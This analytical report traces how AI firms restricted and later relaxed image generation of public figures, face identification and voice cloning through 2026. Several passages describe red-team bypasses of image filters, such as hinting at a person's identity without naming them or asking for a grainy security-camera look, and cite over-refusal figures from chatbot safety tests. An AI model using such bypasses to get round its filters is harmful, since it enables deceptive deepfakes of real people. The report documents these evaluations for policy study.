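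OpenAI relaxed the limit after the fake celebrity nudes had become public. The idea that visible danger sustains restraint would predict more caution, or at least a longer wait. However, the known victims had been targeted with another company's model, which made it easier for OpenAI to argue that its own filters would prevent the same abuse.

Stable Diffusion could also draw public figures, yet OpenAI kept its block on them for another 946 days. Customer demand is the most likely explanation for the difference. Many users wanted to edit pictures of themselves and their families and could switch to a rival, while fewer needed a realistic picture of a president. As with Google's chatbot, a rival seems to have mattered most when it offered something ordinary customers used often.

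### DALL-E 3 and public figures

OpenAI built DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT in October 2023. ChatGPT turned the user's request into the final prompt for the image generator, which gave OpenAI more ways to keep out public figures. ChatGPT could refuse a request, and other safeguards checked the conversation for forbidden content and compared the text with lists of blocked names. If a request got through, ChatGPT could rewrite it without the name. In one of OpenAI's examples, it changed a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii to a request for "a political leader" doing the same.

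Removing names from prompts did not always stop DALL-E 3 from depicting real people. An early version sometimes drew a real celebrity when the prompt mentioned only "a famous pop-star", so OpenAI added a classifier that looked for public figures in the finished picture and removed any it recognised.

OpenAI tested the system with 500 artificial prompts asking for public figures. With the early version, 2.5% of the images contained one, and with the launch version none did. Zero failures in 500 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. OpenAI then tried 500 prompts from early users that it had found likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image system blocked another 29.0%, and about 0.7% produced a public figure. The rest produced images without one.

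These results are good evidence that the block worked against direct requests, but it was weaker against people who tried to evade it. OpenAI's outside testers found that they could get images of a public figure by hinting at the person's identity without giving the name. They could also make invented events more believable by asking for the grainy look of a security camera.

### The change of 25 March 2025

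On 25 March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's standard image generator with one built into its GPT-4o model. The new generator could follow long instructions, produce photorealistic images and transform uploaded ones. It could also depict many public figures from a text request alone. OpenAI announced in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it would no longer block images of adult public figures, but that they could opt out of being depicted. Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, called the policy much more permissive than the one for DALL-E.

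Public figures now had the same protection as anyone in an uploaded photograph. OpenAI still tried to block sexual images and material that violated its rules on violence, hate and illegal activity. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), it promised stricter limits for requests involving real people, especially on nudity and graphic violence.

Stricter rules still applied to children. Users could not generate photorealistic images of public figures under 18 or edit uploaded photographs of children. To enforce the editing rule, OpenAI trained a classifier to label uploads as showing a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult, or no photorealistic person. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it correctly labelled 97% of the photorealistic children. About one in five of the images it labelled as children were something else, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.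 A young-looking adult might therefore be unable to edit a selfie, which seems a reasonable trade-off for detecting more images of children.

OpenAI's other tests show why it might have wanted to refuse less. It compared the system's filters alone with the filters plus refusals by the chatbot, using difficult requests from outside testers across all types of forbidden content. The refusals cut the rate of forbidden output from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the rate of wrongly refused requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. On requests meant to resemble real use, the rate of forbidden output was about 7% with or without the refusals. The tests do not give a separate failure rate for real people.

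### Jang's argument against blanket refusals

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, defended the change that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang mainly argued that a blanket refusal feels safe to a developer because the harm it prevents is easy to imagine, while nobody sees the jokes, lessons or inventions it also prevents. Jang thought it was wrong to require that such everyday benefits be justified against hypothetical worst cases.

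Jang also argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what everyone else may create. OpenAI's staff kept discovering uses they had not expected. Earlier systems had also refused to make a person in a picture heavier or make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that those features were offensive. Jang proposed separating staff members' discomfort from the likelihood of real harm, and using more precise technical controls to block the harm.

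Jang wanted public figures to decide for themselves through an opt-out list, rather than have OpenAI judge who was "important enough" to deserve special protection. Jang expected some people to conclude that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, but thought that conclusion was unfair to the research behind the policy. Willison (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, welcomed the change, having earlier felt that AI companies were imposing San Francisco's values on the rest of the world.

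The argument for letting public figures opt out, rather than requiring their consent in advance, is strongest for political satire. If OpenAI required consent, few politicians would agree to be mocked, and a rule meant to prevent deception would also protect them from ridicule. The argument is weaker for realistic images of events that never happened, because much of the harm falls on viewers, who cannot opt out of being deceived.

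Opting out also shifts work from the company to the person depicted. They have to know that ChatGPT can draw them and that a form exists, and fill it in before anyone makes a damaging picture. A president has staff for this, but a local councillor or someone newly famous probably does not. Jang described the list as open to anyone the models could depict, while OpenAI's system card offered it to public figures, so it is unclear whether people on the edge of public life can use it. BGR objected that OpenAI was letting people make deepfakes too easily. OpenAI later moved from opt-out to opt-in for celebrities in video, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston*.

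Jang presented the change as the result of OpenAI's own learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested other possible reasons, including permissive rivals such as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and American political pressure to moderate content less. Both are plausible, but competition does not explain well why OpenAI waited until March 2025, since rivals had offered pictures of public figures since 2022. The new model is a better clue to the timing, because OpenAI had to write new rules for it anyway and could now check pictures with a model trained to reason about its policies.

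### Google and xAI put limits back

Developers have also restored limits after a scandal. In February 2024, soon after Google changed Bard's name to Gemini, users posted pictures the chatbot had made of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. On 22 February, Google paused all image generation of people in Gemini.

Gemini's problem arose from an attempt to correct the kind of bias towards lighter skin that Google's researchers had reported in Imagen. OpenAI had introduced a similar correction in DALL-E 2 in July 2022, for requests like "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, it made users 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. But this kind of correction produces absurd results when a request refers to a group whose history is well known. The day after the pause, Google's Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had not allowed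 for such cases, and that Gemini had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that month that he expected the feature to return within a couple of weeks. Google began restoring it on 28 August 2024, 188 days after the pause, at first only for paying customers. Google still blocked photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and all pictures of children. No regulator had ordered the pause, and rivals kept offering images of people throughout. Google therefore kept the limit for six months out of embarrassment, despite competition, although the harm had more to do with accuracy and the company's reputation than with physical safety or privacy.

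The episode may have influenced other developers. In 2025 OpenAI tested whether its new generator gave people the wrong race in requests such as "the founding fathers". It reported a score of 97%, against 92% for DALL-E 3. Willison thought this part of the system card seemed inspired by Gemini's mistakes.

In late December 2025 X, Musk's social network, added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Many used it to edit photos of women on the site to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, including some pictures of children.

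The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures Grok posted in that time. The New York Times estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The Center did not examine the original photographs or requests, so it could not tell how many of the people had consented. Either estimate implies far more abuse than anyone had documented for OpenAI's generators.

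On 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, although the separate Grok app remained free. This made abusers easier to trace but did not forbid abuse such as editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. That day X said it had stopped Grok's account from making such edits for all users, including paying subscribers. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January.

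The timing suggests that governments had a large part in the broader restriction. xAI introduced the paywall only after users had been complaining for about two weeks. It imposed the broader restriction five days later, when two countries were blocking Grok and two investigations were under way. Despite the new limit, Reuters journalists still got sexualised pictures from Grok in tests published in early February, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

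Google switched off a whole feature because of embarrassing pictures, while xAI kept its feature running and restricted it in steps, although it did far more harm to real people. A developer may restore a limit after a scandal, but how far it goes seems to depend heavily on the company and on who is pressuring it.

### OpenAI's rules in 2026

OpenAI kept its opt-out system for public figures when it updated its image rules in July 2025. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) also barred users from editing pictures of any real person without explicit consent, and from making images to impersonate, harass or defraud people. In October 2025, the company's general *Usage policies* restricted the use of a person's realistic image or voice without consent.

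The Grok scandal does not appear to have made OpenAI restore its old block on public figures. On 21 April 2026, three months after xAI's restrictions, OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0. It warned in the system card that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing political and sexual deepfakes. OpenAI relied on checks of the request, the uploaded pictures and the finished image, and added an invisible watermark to help trace pictures back to its products.

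OpenAI tested these checks with requests designed to produce forbidden images of many kinds.

| Test result | Standard mode | "Thinking" mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Rule-breaking images caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Rule-breaking images missed | 27 | 58 |

OpenAI also reported that more than 99% of the results in each mode were safe, but that figure includes images that never broke a rule, so the detection rate is the better measure of the filters. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before generating an image, the filters missed one rule-breaking image in eight. The model produced fewer such images in that mode, so the share of all images that broke a rule and got past the filters was about the same in both modes.

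These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because most people do not make requests designed to defeat the filters. But when OpenAI released its next image model on 8 September, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with its products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). If one in a million were a harmful fake that the filters missed, that would be more than 3,000 a week. The new model was also better at preserving the appearance of people and objects in reference photographs, which helps with faking a picture of a neighbour as well as with editing a family picture.

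Outside tests suggest that OpenAI's ban on misleading images is weak when the images concern politicians. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tried to make images with OpenAI's image generator that spread false claims about candidates, and succeeded 80% of the time (*Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). In December, it reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders (*Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, 2026).

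NewsGuard was looking for failures, so its 80% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary requests produce political fakes. Still, DALL-E 3's block on public figures would probably have stopped many of these images, and Jang argued for dropping it on the assumption that narrower controls could prevent real harm. Those controls still often failed to stop false pictures of politicians more than 20 months after the change.

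## Products that could name a stranger, 2021–2026

Several consumer products could name a person from a picture of their face, but their makers have mostly been slower to allow this than OpenAI was to let its image generators depict famous people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, and five years later it had apparently not resumed naming people in users' photographs. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's ability to read images from the general public for 195 days in 2023, partly because the model recognised some faces, and then trained it to refuse to name anyone. Throughout those years, people could look up a stranger's face on PimEyes, a public search engine for faces.

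### Facebook's deleted face templates

Facebook used to keep a face template for each user who had opted in. The template was a numerical description of the face, much like the face vectors in police systems. When someone posted a photograph, the software compared the faces in it with the templates and suggested whom to tag. It could also alert people who appeared in other users' pictures. On 2 November 2021, Meta announced that it would switch the system off and delete the templates of more than a billion people (Ortutay, 2021, *Facebook is ending its controversial face recognition system*).

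Unlike Google in 2011, Meta was removing a face recognition feature that people already used. Pesenti, Meta's vice president for AI, wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (2021) that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. He said the company had to weigh the benefits against growing public concern, and that regulators had not yet set clear rules. Blind users lost one of the clearest benefits. Facebook's automatic picture descriptions had named people in about 4% of photographs, but would now give only the number of people.

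Pesenti did not mention the lawsuits. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting their face data. It lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook users in Illinois sued over photo tagging, and in February 2021 a federal judge approved a $650 million settlement. Texas, where only the attorney general can enforce a similar law, sued three months after the shutdown. Meta settled that case for $1.4 billion in July 2024.

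EFF argues that Meta stopped using face recognition only after it faced legal and financial consequences. The Illinois settlement, about eight months before the shutdown, fits that argument. Continuing would have risked more claims, and at $1,000 each, violations against two million people would cost $2 billion. But Meta was also facing a scandal over leaked internal documents and had changed its name five days before the shutdown, so it may simply have wanted some good news.

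The shutdown had exceptions from the start. Pesenti kept face recognition for recovering locked accounts, checking identities in financial products and unlocking personal devices, and still thought it useful for preventing fraud. Meta also planned to keep exploring face recognition that ran entirely on a person's device, including for future products.

Meta brought back face matching in a limited form in October 2024. When its systems flagged an advert as a possible scam using a celebrity's picture, they compared the face with the celebrity's profile pictures. Meta said it deleted the face data immediately after the check. It also began testing video selfies for account recovery. Both uses were close to the exceptions Pesenti had listed, and neither let users identify a stranger. If they don't count as relaxations, Meta's restraint on face identification had lasted 1,860 days by 6 December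 2026 and was still in force.

### Name Tag

Meta came closest to ending that restraint with its camera-equipped Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses. It tried to include face recognition in the first version in 2021 but dropped the plan because of technical difficulties and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). On 13 February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta had revived the idea under the internal name Name Tag and might launch it that year. The wearer would look at someone, and Meta's AI assistant would supply the person's name and other information.

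Meta's engineers had considered two versions, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). One would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms. The other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram, including strangers.

In an internal memo, staff at Meta's Reality Labs division described the political situation in the United States as a good time to launch the feature. They expected that the groups most likely to attack the company "would have their resources focused on other concerns". Staff evidently saw public criticism as a real obstacle and hoped to reduce it through timing. The memo is evidence that scrutiny had been helping to keep the feature off the market, but not that Meta had found an answer to the criticism.

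Meta planned to introduce Name Tag at a conference for blind people before offering it to everyone. Blind people have an obvious use for glasses that tell them who has just walked into a room. Three US senators wrote to Meta on 17 March to demand details of the plan, and they accepted that the feature might help blind people (Senator Markey's office, 2026). A public launch would still have let wearers identify strangers, and Meta could have offered the feature only to blind users if they were its main concern.

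EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, asked federal and state regulators to block Name Tag on the day the Times published its story, and more than 70 organisations urged Meta to abandon the plan. In a statement quoted in Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*, Meta replied, "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not." It added that it would take a "very thoughtful approach" before releasing anything of the kind.

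### The code on 50 million phones

On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that it had found code for the face-recognition feature in the Meta AI app, which connects Meta's smart glasses to the wearer's phone. The feature was switched off, but its core components had been in the app since as early as January, according to *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*.

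The code would have turned each face the glasses captured into a template and compared it with templates stored on the phone. If it found no match, it would have cropped the picture of the face, indexed it and kept it on the phone for later processing. EFF confirmed WIRED's findings by analysing the app's code without running it.

Storing the templates on the phone suggests that Meta was building the narrower version of Name Tag. If each template takes up 500 bytes, templates for 5,000 friends would need only 2.5 megabytes, while templates for a billion public accounts would need 500 gigabytes, more than most phones can hold. Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* also suggests that the tool may have been meant to help wearers recognise people they had met before. Even this version would have had to scan strangers, because software must analyse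 a face to tell whether it belongs to a friend.

Meta removed the code in an update on 5 June, one day after WIRED's report. Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, told WIRED that the feature was purely exploratory and that "No final decision has been made on what to do here, if anything". He also said Meta could not answer questions about how it would work because "the feature does not exist". *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta denied the timing of the removal was related to WIRED's report. The denial is hard to believe, although Meta may have started preparing the update when WIRED first asked for comment.

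For about five months, Meta distributed the working parts of a face identification system to millions of phones, and the public learned of it from journalists. No customer could use the dormant feature, so it did not end Meta's restraint. It does weaken the company's record of openness, because Pesenti had promised in 2021 that Meta would be public about how it intended to use such technology.

Meta's legal trouble continued after the code was removed. In September a parent from Illinois, a parent from California and a child of each sued the company in federal court in Illinois. According to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026), their complaint alleges that Meta trained and tested NameTag on Facebook and Instagram photographs of users and non-users without their consent. PR Newswire's *Wexler Boley & Elgersma LLP Files Lawsuit Accusing Meta* (2026),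 a law firm's announcement of what appears to be the same case, gives the filing date as 4 September. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* notes that the software was never released. If the plaintiffs win, companies could owe damages for developing face identification that they never release.

Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reported that on 29 October two Democratic senators opened an inquiry into wider allegations that the glasses capture sensitive images of wearers and bystanders without consent, and that Meta trains its AI models on those images.

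### Faces that GPT-4 had learned

Meta had built its system to match faces, whereas GPT-4 picked up the ability from its general training. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 as a model that accepted pictures and text, but most users could enter only text until 25 September. In July the New York Times explained part of the delay in a story that the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald also ran, under the title *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people’s faces*. OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal said in the story that GPT-4 could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other people at the company.

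Like the image generators, GPT-4 had learned famous faces from its training data. It could not recognize people who appear in few images online, as The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn’t want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* pointed out. PimEyes and Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, instead compare a face with huge collections of pictures from the internet. They can therefore identify a private person from a single photograph on an old club website, which GPT-4 almost certainly could not do.

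The model's limits made it less dangerous, but Agarwal warned that they also meant it might make up a name if a user showed it someone on the verge of fame. OpenAI also worried about what the model would say about people's gender or emotional state. The Times added that releasing the feature could cause legal trouble in Illinois and Europe, where companies need people's consent to use their face data.

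Some people got the image feature before September. By July, Microsoft had given it to some users of its Bing chatbot, who saw a message saying that a "privacy blur" was hiding faces. OpenAI gave more than a thousand testers access over three months. Of the requests OpenAI sampled, 20% asked for general explanations or descriptions of a picture, including "who is this?".

### What the refusal tests measured

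When OpenAI released image input, it required the model to refuse to identify people from their faces. The rule covered requests to name someone or to say whether two pictures showed the same person. The model also had to refuse most questions about a person's age or race.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would refuse to identify people, using public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of its own employees to represent private and semi-private people. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reported that the model refused more than 98% of identification requests and that OpenAI had steered its accuracy down to 0%. The accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about 20% of the time. The 0% score therefore means that the model had learned not to answer, and it could still have recognised many of the faces.

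OpenAI's limit is easier to reverse than the one Meta imposed in 2021. Meta deleted its face templates and would have to build new ones, while OpenAI could let its model name people again by changing how it trained the model to respond. The tests used fairly direct requests, so users who disguised their purpose may have had more success. OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect".

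OpenAI presented the rule as open to question, asking whether models should identify public figures such as the computing pioneer Alan Turing and whether blind people should get special consideration. In July it had been considering letting well-known people opt out of being identified, as Google did for its celebrity recognition tool. In March 2025 OpenAI adopted an opt-out for public figures who didn't want to be drawn, but a feature that draws famous people is less likely than one that identifies them to be used to track down private individuals.

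### What blind testers wanted

Blind and low-vision people, who had the best case for a looser rule, tested the product from the beginning. In March 2023, Be My Eyes, a company that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began using GPT-4 to describe photographs. The trial grew from nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers to 16,000 by September, when they were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

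Jonathan Mosen, a blind businessman in New Zealand, used the app to find out which hotel dispenser held shampoo and which held conditioner. At first it also described people's faces, but by July it had stopped, and its responses stated that faces had been obscured for privacy reasons. Mosen was disappointed and felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. Other testers wanted to know what people they met looked like, and some wanted descriptions of relatives who had died.

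In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes shared the testers' frustration but asked only for faces to be described, accepting that identifying people raised legal questions that would take longer to resolve. A week later OpenAI wrote that it was designing safeguards to let the app describe faces without naming anyone, and that it hoped one day to let blind users identify people too.

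Thousands of testers told the developers what they had lost to the blanket refusal, though Jang later argued that such losses are often invisible. OpenAI responded by narrowing the block on descriptions but kept the block on names. A sighted person can recognise a friend but usually can't name a stranger in the street, so equal treatment for blind people does not require a tool that names everyone. The narrower version of Name Tag would come close to giving blind people what sighted people have, if Meta could build it without storing the faces of passers-by.

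### Chatbot rules after 2023

Other chatbot developers adopted similar limits. When Google added picture uploads to Bard in July 2023, the chatbot would not discuss images of people. In its published 2024 instructions, Anthropic told Claude to respond as if it could not recognise any face, so it would not name anyone, even a celebrity, unless something else in the picture, such as a caption, identified them. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred customers from building facial recognition databases without people's consent.

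A developer can change how a chatbot responds to faces with any new model, without announcing it, so the rules of 2023 to 2025 are weak evidence of what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do with a celebrity's photograph in December 2026. If a developer relaxed its rules unannounced, it would most likely do so for public figures, since OpenAI had raised that question in 2023 and naming a president reveals nothing private. A change that let chatbots name private people would be easier to notice, because the developer would probably need to connect the model to a face search engine.

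### PimEyes and the students' glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students turned a pair of Meta's smart glasses into a system that automatically captured the faces of people nearby and ran them through face search engines, including PimEyes. They built this rough version of the broader Name Tag from products already on sale, more than a year before the Times reported Meta's plan.

Meta's restraint did not stop a determined person from identifying strangers, but the extra work could still deter a man who is merely curious about a woman on a train. A switch in an app millions already have would remove that obstacle.

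Meta and OpenAI, like Amazon and Microsoft, kept their limits after substitutes appeared. However, Meta has remarked that its competitors already sold face recognition, and it might one day use that argument to justify a launch.

### Why these limits lasted

Biometric privacy laws probably did the most to preserve the limits. They allow a company to match the faces of people who have consented, but a passer-by has not consented, and the software must analyse a face before it can identify the person. Asking the wearer for consent does not solve that problem. The laws also threaten Meta more than they do a small search engine, because Meta has far more money for plaintiffs to pursue.

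But the legal threat is a limited deterrent. The Texas settlement was less than 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, and Meta put NameTag code on people's phones less than two years after agreeing to it. If the law were the only reason for the 2021 shutdown, Meta might have kept offering face identification in places with weaker rules. The shutdown applied everywhere, so reputation or the difficulty of running different systems must have mattered too.

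Meta retreated quickly in June partly because the feature was easy to detect. Anyone can download an app and study its code, but outsiders usually cannot inspect a system that runs on a company's own servers. Meta chose to match faces on the phone, which was better for privacy but also made the feature easier to find. Even so, the code was publicly available for about five months before journalists reported it.

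One plausible reason for the restraint up to 2025 is that naming people in pictures would have earned companies little. Automatic photo tags were convenient, but few people were likely to leave Facebook because they had to type a friend's name, and OpenAI could sell a chatbot that described pictures without naming anyone in them. Smart glasses are different because recognising people could be a reason to buy a pair. Meta revived its plan when the capability became more valuable to its business, with no apparent change in the danger to strangers.

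The role of visible victims is less clear. Engadget reported that social media influencers were using Meta's glasses to harass and record women, and it was easy to imagine what they would do if the glasses could also name those women. But the reported harassment involved the camera, not facial recognition, and it did not stop Meta from building NameTag. The wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and others came from police searches, not consumer products. Critics of the glasses had a convincing demonstration and a frightening prospect, but no well-known case of a stalker using Meta's own software to find someone, because Meta had not released it.

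## Voice cloning, 2023–2026

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that can copy a person's voice from 15 seconds of speech, and said it would not release it widely for the time being. OpenAI has since let more customers clone voices, but on 6 December 2026, 982 days after the announcement, customers still needed its approval to do so. Other companies have sold voice cloning to the public since before the announcement.

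### How a model copies a voice

Voice Engine turns text into speech. OpenAI trained it on recordings paired with transcripts, so that it learned to predict the sounds a particular kind of speaker would most probably make when reading a particular text. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the user supplies a 15-second sample of someone's voice and the text to be spoken. The model then starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result closely matches how that person would say the words. Google's Imagen made pictures from noise in a similar way.

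Voice Engine needs no extra training for each new speaker, so copying another voice takes almost no work and very little audio. Doctors at an American neuroscience institute used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the sample from a video recorded for a school project, the kind of video a fraudster could also use.

Cloning threatens voice passwords. Some banks store a numerical description of a customer's voice and compare callers' voices with it. A good enough clone might pass that check, and it can speak any phrase the bank asks for. A customer whose voice has been cloned can't change it the way they would change a stolen password.

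Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports that scammers have used cloned voices to pose as relatives in distress, celebrities and politicians. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice, according to Value The Markets' *OpenAI reveals Voice Engine*. The US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in such calls illegal the next month.

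### A launch that became a preview

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and began demonstrating it to policymakers the following summer. In September 2023 it used the model for ChatGPT's voice mode, and in November it gave developers six preset voices, each made from a 15-second sample recorded by a professional actor. Willison (2024) knew that short samples could produce good clones but was still surprised that OpenAI had made these voices that way. The public was therefore already listening to cloned voices while OpenAI withheld the ability to choose whose voice to clone.

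OpenAI planned to launch a voice-cloning feature called Custom Voices on 7 March 2024, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. The first 100 developers would have had to show that their products had a social benefit or used the technology responsibly. OpenAI had also set prices, at which the speech for a two-minute scam call would have cost a few cents at most. It postponed the launch and announced a preview three weeks later. Only about ten developers would get access, according to a contemporary report in TechYes' *Openai voice generation ai model*.

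The partners included HeyGen, which used Voice Engine to translate videos while keeping the speaker's own voice, and Livox, which makes communication devices for people who cannot speak. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) set out the conditions they had accepted:

- They could not impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right to do so.
- They needed explicit and informed consent from the original speaker.
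- They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices.
- They had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated.

OpenAI also watermarked the audio so that it could trace recordings back to Voice Engine, and monitored how partners used the model.

OpenAI wanted two further safeguards for any broad release, its own or anyone else's: a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" that would block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also encouraged banks to phase out voice passwords, policymakers to explore ways to protect people's voices, the public to learn what AI can fake, and developers to speed up work on tracing where recordings come from.

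This was more specific than anything OpenAI had said in advance about GPT-2 or GPT-3. Outsiders can look for a speaker check and a no-go list, but the social changes are much harder to use as a test, because OpenAI did not say how far any of them had to go or promise to release the model once they had happened.

Safety is a believable motive, since OpenAI had priced the product and still held it back. BGR suggested that the company may also have wanted to avoid controversy in an election year, and OpenAI mentioned the election when it described the risks. But the restriction lasted 13 months after the American vote in November 2024, so the election can explain only part of it. TechCrunch's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025) named scrutiny from regulators as another likely reason.

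### The return of Custom Voices

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing our next-generation audio models* that it was exploring ways to let developers bring their own voices. Developers still had to use preset voices at the time. The Decoder wrote that the newer GPT-4o model, which can produce speech itself, appeared to have replaced Voice Engine.

OpenAI released Custom Voices on 15 December 2025 (*Changelog*, 2026), 626 days after announcing Voice Engine. A week later, Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, described "broader access" to the feature but said OpenAI was limiting it to eligible customers for safety. Customers had to ask OpenAI's sales staff for access. OpenAI advertised the feature mainly as a way to give a company's brand or customer support line a distinctive voice.

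The feature has the name OpenAI chose in 2024 and does the same job, but it runs on later speech models. OpenAI has not explained how much of Voice Engine, if any, survives in them, so one could say that it never released the original model for cloning. Timing the capability is more useful than timing the model, because it makes no difference to a person whose voice has been copied which model was used.

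To clone a voice, a customer uploads two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI's using it to make a synthetic one. OpenAI supplies the sentence in 16 languages, and the request fails if the speaker departs from the script. The second recording, up to a minute long, is the sample to copy. The system rejects the sample if the two speakers do not match. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

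This is roughly the speaker check OpenAI asked for in 2024. It should stop someone who has only a video of the victim, because the victim is unlikely to have read that sentence aloud. It would be less effective against someone who had already cloned the voice elsewhere and could make the clone read the sentence, though that person would have little need for a second clone. OpenAI does not mention the other safeguard, a no-go list, in its guide to the feature, so it is unclear whether the company ever built one.

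OpenAI loosened its rules on synthetic voices again on 16 October 2026, when it let all API customers create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. It told customers not to request imitations of named people. A patient user might still get close to a well-known voice by describing it, but the tool does not accept recordings, so it cannot easily copy a private individual's voice.

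| Possible end of the restraint | Date | Days since 29 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| More approved customers can clone a voice from a recording | 15 December 2025 | 626 |
| Any API customer can create a voice from a description | 16 October 2026 | 931 |
| Any customer can clone a voice from a recording | Not reached by 6 December 2026 | 982 so far |

The first row gives the date of the first relaxation, and the last row gives the date of general availability. These are the two end dates used for every case. The middle row describes a voice feature open to everyone, but it doesn't count as an end date because the feature invents a voice from a description, which was not the danger OpenAI had named.

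ChatGPT users have had even less access to voice cloning. When OpenAI added a new voice model, GPT-Live, to ChatGPT in July 2026, it offered only preset voices and added safeguards against imitating real people, IT Brief UK reported. At the end of that month, OpenAI began watermarking supported GPT-Live audio and extended its public verification tool to audio files, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). This was some progress on tracing recordings, one of the four changes OpenAI had called for. But fraudsters can avoid the watermark by using a system that doesn't add it.

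### VALL-E, Voicebox and the products on sale

Microsoft and Meta announced voice-cloning models before OpenAI did and also kept them private. Microsoft described VALL-E in January 2023, and Meta described Voicebox that June. VALL-E needed about three seconds of someone's speech to clone their voice, and Voicebox needed about two. Both companies warned of misuse. Microsoft also withheld VALL-E 2 in 2024, again warning of misuse, and neither company appears to have released any of these models since.

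These restraints may well be longer than OpenAI's, but they are harder to interpret because, as with Google's Parti, the developers may simply have moved on to newer models. Both companies also published their designs, and independent programmers built their own versions of VALL-E from Microsoft's paper. Like OpenAI, Microsoft kept a powerful model private while selling voice cloning with controls. Customers of Azure, its cloud service, can create a synthetic version of a person's voice, but Microsoft requires a recording in which the speaker gives their name and agrees to let a named company use the voice.

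Meanwhile, the start-up ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning to the public since 2023. That year another start-up, Coqui, published the weights of XTTS, so people could run the model themselves and copy a voice from a clip of about six seconds. NVIDIA sells companies a cloning system that runs entirely on their own machines. NVIDIA's *How do I build a voice cloning system* presents this as a benefit because recordings never leave the organisation, but running the system locally also prevents NVIDIA from monitoring it for misuse.

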